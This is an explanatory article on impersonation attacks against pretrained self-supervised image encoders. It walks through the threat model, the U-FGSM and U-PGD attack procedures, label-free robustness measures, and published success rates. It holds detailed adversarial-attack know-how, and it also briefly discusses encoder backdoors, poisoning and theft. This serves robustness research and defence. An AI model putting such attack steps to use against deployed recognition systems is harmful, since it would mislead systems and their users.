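# Impersonation attacks on self-supervised encoders: adversarial training and certified robustness

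## Pretrained encoders and the impersonation attack

An impersonation attack is a small, calculated change to an image that makes a recognition system assign it the class of a different image, which the attacker chose in advance. The attack targets the system's encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called its representation. A separate and usually much smaller model, the downstream classifier, assigns a class to the representation. Many developers download a public encoder and train only the classifier, so an attacker can study the encoder without ever seeing the classifier. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) measured how often these attacks succeed and whether some extra training on attacked images makes an encoder more resistant to them.

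ResNet-50, the network design behind most of the encoders in their study, takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and outputs a representation of 2,048 numbers. These representations are useful because photographs with similar content tend to get representations that lie close together, so even a very simple classifier can separate cats from dogs. An impersonation attack exploits the same property. If the attacker can move a cat's representation in among those of dogs, a classifier the attacker has never seen will probably label the cat a dog.

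### How an encoder learns without labels

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images, using a task built from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, a widely used variety, the encoder learns to match two altered copies of one photograph and distinguish them from copies of other photographs. In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained one such encoder, MoCo v2, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's experiments centre on this encoder.

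A training step begins with one photograph and two random alterations of it, known as views. *Less is More* (2024), a study that applied MoCo to CT scans, lists random cropping, horizontal flipping and blurring as the version 2 alterations. The encoder turns one view into a vector $q$, the query. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, the momentum encoder, turns the other view into a vector $k^+$, the positive key. Meanwhile a queue in memory holds the keys of photographs from earlier steps, and these are the negatives, $k^-$. The training program then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the following loss:

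$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k^-} e^{(q \cdot k^- \, - \, q \cdot k^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

The dot product $q \cdot k$ measures how similar two vectors are, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Chen and colleagues got their best results with $\tau = 0.2$. Suppose the two views of one photograph have similarity 0.9 and the queue holds 1,000 negatives, each with similarity 0.1 to the query. Each negative adds about 0.018 to the sum, and the loss is about 2.96. If training pushes the negatives down to similarity 0, the loss drops to about 2.49. Pulling the two views closer together also lowers the loss.

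The queue lets MoCo use many negatives with a batch of only 256 images. SimCLR, a rival method, takes its negatives from the current batch, so it needs very large batches. The keys in MoCo's queue come from slightly older versions of the network, so the momentum encoder changes slowly to keep old and new keys comparable.

This procedure uses no class labels such as "cat" or "dog". To find out whether the representations separate such classes anyway, researchers freeze the encoder and use labels to train a linear probe, a classifier with a single linear layer, on top of it. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear probe on MoCo v2 reached 67.5% accuracy after 200 passes through the training images and 71.1% after 800, compared with 76.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

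Training makes the representation fairly stable under random cropping, flipping and blurring. But the loss contains no term for alterations computed deliberately to change the representation, and this gap matters for security.

### Why many systems share one encoder

Training an encoder takes far more computation than training a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues needed 53 hours on a machine with eight GPUs to train MoCo v2 for 200 passes through the data, and they presented that as the less demanding option. *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) notes that SimCLR's developers used 128 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips. A ten-class linear classifier on ResNet-50 features has about 20,000 parameters, while the encoder has more than 20 million.

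The same features also carry over to tasks for which nobody designed them. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), the original MoCo paper, reported that a system for locating objects in photographs scored 55.9 in average precision when it started from a MoCo encoder, and 53.5 when it started from an encoder trained with ImageNet's labels. (Those systems went on adjusting the encoder during their own training, which a linear probe does not.)

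Developers therefore reuse existing encoders. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google has released SimCLR encoders and Meta has released MoCo, while OpenAI and Clarifai have sold access to encoders as a service. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of public pretrained encoders as common practice. As a result, a weakness in a popular encoder may appear in every classifier that depends on it, including those whose owners keep them secret.

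### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model defines what an attacker knows, what they can do and what counts as success. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's threat model, the attacker has white-box access to the encoder, which means they can compute its output for any image and also the gradient, the direction to change each pixel value to move that output. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can compute both. The attacker has no access to the downstream classifier's weights and doesn't use its answers to build the attack. They do have one image of the class they want to imitate, and they can submit an altered image to the system.

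In the study's example, the attacker starts with a photograph of a cat and picks a photograph of a dog as the target. They use a gradient method to change the cat's pixels in small steps, bringing the encoder's output for the cat as close as they can to its output for the dog. A person still sees a cat, but the private classifier receives only the encoder's output, and if the attack has worked, it labels the picture "dog". In the experiments, a linear probe served as the private classifier, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not use it to compute the attack.

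An attacker can steer a model they know nothing about by bringing the attacked image's representation close enough to the target's. If the two representations were identical, any classifier would give both images the same label. In practice some distance remains, and for a linear classifier we can calculate how much is tolerable. Such a classifier gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot r + b_k$ for a representation $r$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the attacked cat's representation differs from the dog's by an error vector $e$. The lead of "dog" over class $k$ then changes by $(w_{dog} - w_k) \cdot e$, which is at most $\|w_{dog} - w_k\| \, \|e\|$ in size. The cat gets the dog's label as long as, for every other class $k$, this bound is below the dog photograph's own lead over that class. Not knowing the weights $w$ matters little to the attacker, because a shorter $e$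 lowers the bound whatever the weights are.

The same calculation shows where the attack can fail. The dog photograph may lie so close to a decision boundary that a small error changes the label to a third class. The classifier may already mislabel the dog photograph, which the attacker cannot check. Or the encoder may be stable enough that no permitted change to the cat photograph brings its representation near the dog's. Of these obstacles, the encoder's publisher can influence only the last. The threat model also assumes that the system runs exactly the encoder the attacker downloaded, but some developers adjust the encoder's weights for their own task.

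Lei and colleagues use nearly the same threat model and call the target a "threat image". They also require one method to work across different datasets and downstream tasks, including image search. Petrov and Kwiatkowska had published a targeted attack on pretrained encoders in 2022, although Lei and colleagues present theirs as the first.

### Untargeted attacks, backdoors and stolen encoders

Researchers have studied several other attacks on encoders, but results for one attack are little evidence about another. The most similar to impersonation is the untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. On a classifier with 1,000 classes, that means any of 999 wrong answers. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for Siamese and Persian cats, so labelling a Siamese as a Persian would count. Zhou and colleagues built an untargeted attack called AdvEncoder for an attacker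 who also has the public encoder and no knowledge of the downstream task. It computes a single noise pattern that the attacker can add to any image, meant to move the image's representation far from where it started, in no particular direction.

An impersonation attack is targeted, and Lei and colleagues count it as successful only if it changes the label to the target's class. An untargeted attack tries to move an image's representation away from the original, while a targeted attack tries to move it closer to someone else's, so an encoder could resist one better than the other. A high success rate for untargeted attacks is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often impersonation succeeds.

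To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the finished encoder misbehaves when an input contains a trigger, then waits for developers to adopt it. Zhou and colleagues place backdoors and data poisoning in the training phase, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, in the phase when the model is in use. Impersonation attacks use adversarial examples and leave the published weights unchanged, so verifying that a download is authentic gives a developer some protection against tampering after release but not against impersonation.

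Encoder theft has a different aim, which is to get a comparable encoder without paying to develop one. Sha and colleagues consider a company that sells representations through an online service and keeps the weights private. The thief sends in images, collects the representations and trains a substitute network to reproduce them. In one of their tests, the thief copied a MoCo encoder using images from a different dataset than the one it was trained on, and a classifier on the copy agreed with a classifier on the original in about 84% of cases. An impersonator doesn't need to steal an encoder that is already public. If the encoder is private, though, theft could come first, and Sha and colleagues describe a stolen copy as a stepping stone to adversarial examples.

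### How large a change the attacker may make

If the attacker could change the image without limit, impersonation would be trivial, because the attacker could submit the dog photograph. The threat model therefore includes a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Petrov and Kwiatkowska scale these values to run from 0 to 1 and test encoders with budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the budgets are 12.75 and 25.5.

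| Budget | ε, on the scale from 0 to 1 | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in robustness tests on ImageNet | 0.016 | 4 |
| Common in robustness tests on smaller images | 0.031 | 8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.039 | 10 |
| Petrov and Kwiatkowska, smaller budget | 0.05 | about 13 |
| Petrov and Kwiatkowska, larger budget | 0.10 | about 25 |

The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values by the full amount. At ε = 0.10, a mid-grey pixel at level 128 can end up anywhere between 103 and 153. These changes may go unnoticed on fur, but would probably show as grain on a plain wall.

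Petrov and Kwiatkowska define the budget as small enough that the altered image means the same to a viewer as the original. A budget of 0.10 seems to meet that definition if viewers only need to recognize a cat as a cat, but probably not if the alteration must also go unnoticed. They describe the changes that fool ordinary encoders at this budget as looking like noise. How much that matters depends on the system under attack, since visible noise can't alert anyone if no person looks at the image. Any change that fits within the usual limits of 4 or 8 levels also fits within 25, so a smaller budget can't make the attack easier, and success rates measured at 0.10 probably overstate what the same attack would achieve under those limits.

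Defenders also design their methods against the budget. A publisher protecting an encoder doesn't know which classes its users will care about. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the encoder's training data so that the network learns to give them nearly the same representations as the originals. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can move the output beyond a stated bound. For encoders, the proof usually holds with a stated high probability.

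## How the attack is computed and how its success is measured

### Matching a representation instead of a label

Early attacks on neural networks worked through the class scores. The attacker picked a wrong label and adjusted the pixels until the network assigned it. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at an internal layer instead. They took a source image and a "guide" image from another class, and looked for a small change to the source that would make the network's representation of it match the guide's. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), writes the problem as:

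$$\min_{x'} \; \|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the source, $x_t$ is the guide and $f_l$ is the output of the network's layer $l$. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget.

This formula contains no class label, but the attack still changed the predicted class. Sabour and colleagues attacked 100 random pairs of ImageNet images on Caffenet, a network trained with labels, at the layer just before the class scores. With pixel changes of at most 10 levels out of 255, Caffenet gave the attacked image the guide's class in 95% of cases and never the source's. Other networks gave it the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

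In those tests the class scores came from the network's own final layer, trained along with the rest. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that the attacker can't see. A developer copies a public "teacher" network, freezes its first $K$ layers and trains the remaining layers on private data to get a "student". The attacker has the teacher, knows which layers are frozen, and may submit as few as one image to the student. The attack changes an image so that its output at layer $K$ matches the target image's. If the match is perfect, every later layer receives the same numbers for both images, so the student classifies them the same way whatever its private weights are. Wang and colleagues built students to recognize faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. They limited visible changes using DSSIM, an image-quality measure that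 tracks human perception more closely than a per-pixel limit does.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes a related family of attacks, called "headless" because the attacker doesn't need the classification head. One of them lowered the accuracy of a classifier of small images by over 40%. That figure includes wrong answers of any kind.

In face recognition, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) calls an attack impersonation when the attacker wants the system to see one specific other person, and dodging when any wrong person will do. The attackers knew the whole classifier and could raise the target's probability directly instead of matching representations. Three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames with computed colours. All three dodged recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, although one of them needed larger frames to do it against one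 of the two networks. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100% of photographs, depending on the person and the target. Three people are a small sample, but the results fit the expectation that one chosen class is harder to reach than just any wrong class.

### The attack step by step

Petrov and Kwiatkowska brought representation matching to self-supervised encoders by adapting two standard attacks on classifiers. The shorter one, targeted U-FGSM (unsupervised fast gradient sign method), changes the image once:

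$$\hat{x} = \text{clip}\big(x - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \, d(f(x), f(t)))\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the source image, $t$ the target image, $f$ the encoder and $d$ a distance between representations. The gradient $\nabla_x d$ has one entry for each pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would increase the distance. The attacker keeps only the signs of these entries and moves every pixel value by the same amount α in the direction that reduces the distance. The clip function then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

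The signed step ignores the sizes of the gradient entries, even though some pixels matter much more than others. The budget limits each value separately, so changing the less influential values by less doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere. Of all the changes that move each value by at most α, the signed step reduces the distance most, as long as the gradient remains accurate. An encoder is far from linear, so the gradient soon becomes inaccurate as the input changes, and a single large step can easily miss the target.

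Targeted U-PGD (projected gradient descent) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The attacker runs the encoder on the target once, stores the result, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the source, and clip the result.
2. Compute the representation of the current image and its distance to the target's representation.
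3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel value by α against the sign of its gradient entry.
5. Project the image back into the budget, so that any value more than ε away from the original returns to the nearest permitted value.
6. Clip to the range from 0 to 1, and repeat from step 2.

Steps 2 to 6 amount to one formula, in which $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ stands for the projection:

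$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}[\hat{x}_k - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_k} d(f(\hat{x}_k), f(t)))]\big)$$

The table shows one pixel value over five steps. The original value is 0.98, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.02, so the budget allows any value from 0.93 to 1.03. The gradient signs are invented for the example.

| Stage | Sign of gradient | After the move | After projection | After clipping |
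|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start (+0.04) | – | 1.02 | – | 1.00 |
| Step 1 | + | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Step 2 | + | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Step 3 | + | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Step 4 | + | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Step 5 | − | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

By the fifth step, the other 150,527 values have changed too, and raising this one helps again. A single-step attack can't make such corrections.

The random start matters most for the untargeted attack, which pushes an image's representation away from its original position. At the unaltered image, that distance is zero, its minimum, so the attack has no useful gradient to follow until the random start changes the image. A targeted attack begins at a positive distance from its target and can work without a random start, but different starting points give the attacker several attempts.

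Petrov and Kwiatkowska allow any $d$ that is never negative and equals zero only for identical representations, but use Euclidean distance in their experiments. The choice of $d$ can determine whether an attack works. When Lei and colleagues ran their own attack against one MoCo v2 encoder, the Euclidean version made the classifier output the target's class for every CIFAR-10 image, while the version based on cosine similarity never did. They attribute the difference to cosine similarity ignoring vector length. That explanation is plausible, since a linear classifier's scores depend on length, but it can't be complete, because the cosine version did better against a MoCo v3 encoder on another dataset (100% against 73%).

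Lei and colleagues instead train a second network, a generator, which takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass. They train it to bring the altered image's representation closer to the target's, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Once the generator is trained, the attacker can alter new images with little computation, whereas U-PGD starts over for each image. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one fixed noise pattern for all images, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to 35% on average. This is probably because images with different representations need different perturbations to reach the same target.

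### Why many tiny changes add up

Surprisingly, changes this small can make the encoder represent a cat as a dog. Sharif and colleagues repeat an explanation from earlier research: each unit in a network sums its weighted inputs, so slight changes to many inputs can together change the sum a lot.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Take a feature that is a weighted sum of all $n$ = 150,528 pixel values, where each weight is either $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by 0.01. All the contributions now point the same way, and the feature moves by:

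$$n \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01\sqrt{n} \approx 3.88$$

On the scale of an image file, 0.01 is about two and a half levels out of 255. If pixel values vary across photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the signs of the weights are random, the feature's standard deviation is also about 0.25. The attacker has therefore moved the feature by more than 15 standard deviations.

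Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the feature. If each value goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the feature typically moves by about 0.01, which is 388 times less than under the attack. So an encoder can be very stable under ordinary camera noise and still fail under an attack that changes no pixel by more than the noise does. The attack's advantage over random noise also grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and an attack that changes each by 0.01 would move such a feature by only 0.55.

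Near any given image, a deep encoder's outputs behave approximately like weighted sums of the pixel values, with the gradient giving the weights. Impersonation is harder than moving a single feature because the attacker has to bring 2,048 outputs close to particular values at once, but with 150,528 pixel values to adjust, there are usually many ways to do this. Sharif and colleagues tested attacks on a face classifier known to the attacker. When the attacker could alter the whole face digitally, every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 levels per pixel.

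### Other attacks from the same procedure

The procedure doesn't depend on the attacker's goal being a distance. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace $d$ with an arbitrary loss $\mathcal{L}$, any quantity that the attacker can compute from the encoder and differentiate, and have each step increase it:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}[\hat{x}_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{x}_k} \mathcal{L}(f, x, \hat{x}_k))]\big)$$

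They call this $\mathcal{L}$-PGD. Different losses turn it into different attacks, including several that other researchers had proposed separately.

| Loss that the attack increases | Effect |
|---|---|
| Minus the distance to a target's representation | Targeted U-PGD, the impersonation attack |
| Distance to the image's own original representation | Untargeted U-PGD |
| Minus a classifier's loss for a chosen class | The standard targeted attack on a known classifier |
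| A contrastive loss | Moves the image away from another view of the same photograph, relative to other photographs |

The last of these works by raising the encoder's own training loss. In the previous section's example for MoCo, the two views had similarity 0.9 and the loss was about 2.96. If the attacker alters one view so that its similarity to the other falls to 0.5, and the negatives are unchanged, the loss rises to about 4.92. The higher loss means that the encoder is worse at matching the two views.

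In a contrastive loss, the result for one image depends on the others, so another version of the attack, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$-PGD, alters a whole batch of images together. An attack on the contrastive loss has no chosen target, so it isn't an impersonation attack. Researchers use it mainly in training, where they want altered images that are difficult for an encoder, whatever those images resemble.

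### From a matched representation to a wrong label

Wang and colleagues note that a perfect match is hard to achieve in practice because the attack uses up its budget first. It therefore matters how close an imperfect match must be for the attack to succeed.

For a linear probe, the answer follows from the previous section's bound on the score gap, $\|w_{dog} - w_{cat}\|$ times the remaining distance to the target. Suppose the norm of the weight difference is 0.5, the two clean photographs are 10 apart, and the classifier prefers "dog" to "cat" by 2 points on the dog photograph. If the attack reduces the distance to 3, the attacked image's score gap differs from the dog photograph's by at most 1.5, so "dog" still beats "cat". This is guaranteed for any remaining distance below 4.

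The attack may succeed without reaching that distance. Imagine that it moves the cat's representation along the straight line towards the dog's, and that a fraction $q$ of the original distance remains. The score gap on a linear probe changes in proportion to the distance travelled. If the classifier prefers the right answer by $a$ points on the dog photograph and by $b$ points on the cat photograph, the attacked cat's gap in favour of "dog" is:

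$$(1 - q)\,a - q\,b$$

This is positive when $q < a/(a+b)$. When the classifier is equally confident about both photographs, the attacker has to cover half the distance. If the dog photograph lies near the boundary, with $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 2, the attacker has to cover more than 80% of the distance. An attacker with several dog photographs would therefore prefer the one the private classifier is most confident about, but can't tell which one that is.

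Real attacks don't follow a straight line, and real classifiers usually have more than two classes. On the way from cat to dog the representation may enter the region of a third class and stay there. Sharif and colleagues suspect something similar in their experiments with digitally altered eyeglass frames. Impersonation always succeeded against networks that recognized 10 or 143 people, but in only 92% of attempts against one that recognized 2,622. They suggest that other people's classes lay between some attackers and their targets. (They didn't test this explanation, and the networks differed in other ways.)

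An attack's success is less certain against a classifier with several layers than against a linear probe. The classifier's scores may change steeply over a short distance in embedding space, so without its weights nobody can say how close the attacked input's embedding must be to the target's for the classifier to give both the same label.

A developer may also have fine-tuned the encoder. The attacker makes the representations of two images similar under the public encoder $f$, but they may be further apart under the altered encoder $f'$ that the system uses. If the developer froze the first $K$ layers, the attacker can match the images at layer $K$ and the argument about later layers still holds. If every layer has changed, no layer gives the attacker that guarantee. A short fine-tuning may change little, though, and Lei and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked afterwards.

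### Measuring success without labels

The direct measure of an impersonation attack is the impersonation rate, the share of attacked images that a downstream classifier assigns to the target's class. But this rate depends on the classifier, which an encoder's publisher doesn't know. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore propose measures that use only the encoder and a collection of unlabelled images. Below, $r_i$ is the representation of image $x_i$, and $r_{i \to j}$ is its representation after an attack has moved it towards $r_j$.

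**Relative quantile.** This is the fraction of the original distance that remains after a targeted attack:

$$\frac{d(r_{i \to j}, \, r_j)}{d(r_i, \, r_j)}$$

A value of 100% means that the attack made no progress, and 0% means a perfect match. Despite its name, the measure is a plain ratio. It corresponds to $q$ in the straight-line example, so it is the measure closest to what an impersonator cares about. Sabour and colleagues had already plotted the same ratio for more than 20,000 pairs in 2016. With changes of at most 5 levels out of 255, the attack brought the ratio below 80% in 99.9% of pairs.

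A ratio of distances does not measure how crowded the space is. An attacked image may be fairly close to its target and still have many unrelated images closer to it. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. In 71% of their test pairs on Caffenet, the attacked image and its target had the same three nearest neighbours, so most of the attacked images had landed among their target's neighbours.

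**Adversarial margin.** Here the tester attacks both images of a pair, each towards the other, and asks which of them ends up closer to the clean $x_i$:

$$\frac{d(r_i, \, r_{j \to i}) - d(r_i, \, r_{i \to j})}{d(r_i, \, r_j)}$$

The margin is 100% if the attacks move nothing and −100% if both attacks reach a perfect match. A negative margin means that the attacked version of the other image is closer to $x_i$ than the attacked version of $x_i$ is.

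**Overlap risk.** This is the probability that the margin is negative for a random pair of images:

$$P\big[\,d(r_i, \, r_{j \to i}) < d(r_i, \, r_{i \to j})\,\big]$$

Ideally, each of the two images is altered so that its representation comes as close to the other image's as the budget permits. The tester approximates this by running targeted U-PGD.

**Breakaway risk.** This measure concerns untargeted change. The tester looks for the permitted alteration $\hat{x}$ that moves the representation of $x$ furthest from where it started, and then compares it with another random image $x'$:

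$$P\big[\,d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\,\big]$$

The risk is the probability that the altered image is closer to the unrelated image than to its own original.

The measures can give different results from each other and from a classifier. Suppose, for example, that representations are single numbers, with a cat photograph at 0 and a dog photograph at 10. A targeted attack moves the cat to 4, and another moves the dog to 7. The relative quantile for the cat's attack is 60%, the margin is (7 − 4)/10 = 30%, and the pair doesn't count towards the overlap risk. But if a classifier's boundary lies at 3, it labels the attacked cat "dog". Impersonation can therefore succeed even when overlap risk is low, because an impersonator has to move only one image across a boundary, while an overlap requires the two attacked images to pass each other.

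Suppose an untargeted attack moves the cat to −6, and a photograph of a teapot is at −9. The altered cat is 3 away from the teapot and 6 away from its original, so this pair counts towards the breakaway risk. We can't tell from this whether the cat could have reached the dog.

Breakaway risk is the share of all other images that lie closer to the altered image than its original does, so even a small value can represent many images. The estimate for MoCo v2 was 0.254%, or about 2,500 images in a collection of a million. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also counted how often an altered image's nearest neighbour was still its own original. For MoCo v2, this was true of 0% of 1,000 test images.

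One objection to the two risks is that some pairs of photographs are alike, so confusing them may not be a flaw in the encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that such pairs are rare in a varied collection, and that nobody can define "alike" without assuming a particular task. They also argue that an image should in any case be more similar to a barely altered copy of itself than to another photograph. This last argument is convincing when people can't see the change, but less so at ε = 0.10.

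### How far an attack can travel

Each step of U-PGD changes a pixel value by at most α, and projection and clipping never lengthen the move, so after $T$ steps no value can be further than $T\alpha$ from its random starting point. Petrov and Kwiatkowska set α to 0.001 for their label-free measures, so 5 steps can move each value by at most 0.005, and 50 steps by at most 0.05. A value that must move from one edge of the budget to the other has to change by 2ε, which takes at least 100 steps when ε is 0.05 and 200 when it is 0.10.

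So the steps of a short attack with a large budget use little of that budget. Most of the difference between the attacked image and the original may come from the random start, which doesn't bring the image closer to the target. The results for MoCo v2 support this. After 50 steps, the median relative quantile was 20.5% with ε = 0.05 and 21.9% with ε = 0.10, so the attack did slightly worse with twice the budget. A perfect attack couldn't do worse, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. This attack probably did worse because the larger budget brought a larger random disturbance, while the steps could move the image no further than before.

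The same limit affects the estimated risks. Both risks are defined by the most effective change anywhere in the budget, but the published estimates, with ε = 0.05, use only 10 steps for overlap risk and 25 for breakaway risk. Those attacks can travel only 0.01 and 0.025 from their starting points, so the estimates will tend to be too low. A low value may mean that the encoder is stable, or only that the attack stopped early. Sharif and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps of a different gradient method and found that more steps brought little benefit.

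A tester can find out which it is by adding steps, or making them larger, until the result stops improving. This check can fail on networks whose gradients give an attacker little useful direction even though damaging changes exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking. On such a network, even a long attack may stall. Petrov and Kwiatkowska say this is why they also compute certificates, which don't depend on an attack succeeding.

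## Success rates against encoders trained without adversarial examples

### The cat-and-dog test

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured the impersonation rate for nine published encoders trained without adversarial examples. The photographs came from Asirra (spelled "Assira" in the paper), a set of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog images that other researchers had compiled for a CAPTCHA.

For each encoder, they trained a linear probe on ImageNet's labels and kept only the photographs that the probe classified correctly. They then paired cats with dogs and ran targeted U-PGD, using only the encoder, to move each cat's representation towards the dog's and each dog's towards the cat's. They gave the attacked images to the probe and averaged the share of cats it classified as dogs with the share of dogs it classified as cats.

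Because of this filter, the success rate without any attack would be zero, so the attack accounts for every success. The filter also makes the attack a little easier than in practice, since a real attacker might pick a dog photograph that the private classifier gets wrong. Each encoder is also tested on a different set of photographs. The probe on the weakest encoder reached 49.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.1% for the probe on a ResNet-50 trained with labels, so the filter probably left the weakest encoder with fewer and clearer pictures. This could shift the results in either direction, because a clear picture of a cat is harder to disguise but a clear picture of a dog is easier to imitate.

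The averaging may also hide a difference between attacks on cats and attacks on dogs. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds and only five for domestic cats, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't explain how they converted the probe's labels into "cat" and "dog". If they counted any breed as a dog, which seems likely, far more classes would have counted as a success for attacks on cats than for attacks on dogs.

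The table gives the impersonation rates after 3, 10, 30 and 50 attack steps, with the lowest 50-step rate at the top. MAE and MoCo v3 are transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The others are based on ResNet-50.

| Encoder | Training task | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match two views, with negatives from a queue | 34.2% | 62.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
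| SimSiam | Match two views, without negatives | 21.0% | 52.4% | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 12.5% | 43.2% | 74.6% | 83.9% |
| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | As MoCo, with extra negatives that keep an image's texture but not its content | 48.7% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| PixPro | Match corresponding pixels in two views | 43.0% | 71.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| SimCLR | Match two views, with negatives from the batch | 40.0% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
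| ResNet-50 | Predict ImageNet's labels | 41.5% | 76.5% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| MoCo v3 | A version of MoCo for transformers | 21.0% | 52.4% | 82.7% | 90.2% |
| AMDIM | Maximize the information that two views share | 23.2% | 71.9% | 88.9% | 91.0% |

After 50 steps, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against every encoder. Training with labels did not protect the supervised ResNet-50, which had the highest attack success rate at 10 steps and the third highest at 50.

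SimSiam and MoCo v3 have identical rates at 3 and 10 steps, although they use different network designs and their later rates differ. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so these figures deserve some caution. Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't state how many pairs they attacked or give error margins, so a gap of a point or less, like the one between AMDIM and MoCo v3 at 50 steps, may mean nothing.

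### How the ranking changes with the length of the attack

At 3 steps, the attack success rate against AMDIM is 23.2%, about half the rate against the worst encoder. AMDIM is in the middle of the field at 10 steps and has the highest rate at 50. When the encoders are ranked from lowest rate to highest, MoCo v3 drops from a tie for second place at 3 steps to second from last at 50. Over the same range, MoCo v2 climbs from fifth place to first, and the version of MoCo with non-semantic negatives climbs from last to fourth. The gap between the highest and lowest rates narrows from 36 points at 3 steps to 15 at 50.

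This may be partly because a short attack can only change the image slightly. Petrov and Kwiatkowska state a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01 for their sample images, but not for the rates in the table. If they used the same settings throughout, 3 steps could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 from its random starting point, while 50 steps were more than enough to cross the whole budget. A low rate at 3 steps would then mean that the encoder's output changes slowly at first, but a longer attack could still succeed.

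Among the ordinary encoders, MAE is the most robust against impersonation at 3 and 10 steps, but MoCo v2 is level with it at 30, and both MoCo v2 and SimSiam have lower success rates at 50. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's description of MAE as the most robust therefore holds only for the shorter attacks. The test ended at 50 steps, and between 30 and 50 MAE's rate rose by 9.3 points, MoCo v3's by 7.5 and MoCo v2's by 2.0. The order might well change again in a test with 200 steps.

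The longest attack matters most for security because the attacker decides when to stop. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, so 50 steps on one image should take seconds on a single graphics card. A defender who chose AMDIM over MoCo v2 because of the 3-step rates would be using the encoder that does worse against longer attacks.

Even 76.4% probably understates what a persistent attacker could do against MoCo v2, because it is the success rate for one attempt with one target. An attacker with another dog photograph could use it as a new target and submit a second image. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because some cat photographs are presumably harder to disguise than others whatever the target, but a second attempt can't lower the attacker's overall chance of success.

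### Label-free measures and the impersonation rate

Encoders that score well on Petrov and Kwiatkowska's label-free measures should have low impersonation rates if those measures are to replace an impersonation test. The results for ordinary encoders are discouraging for overlap risk, the probability that two attacked images cross over in representation space.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Distance left after 50 steps (median) | Impersonation rate, 50 steps |
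|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 20.5% | 76.4% |
| SimSiam | 40.7% | 28.1% | 80.6% |
| MAE | 19.8% | 33.7% | 83.9% |
| AMDIM | 34.3% | 44.3% | 91.0% |

Across these four encoders, the closer the attack brought images to their targets, as measured by the relative quantile at a budget of 0.05, the less often it fooled the encoder's probe. It fooled AMDIM's probe most often even though it left AMDIM's images furthest from their targets, and it fooled MoCo v2's probe least often after bringing those images closest.

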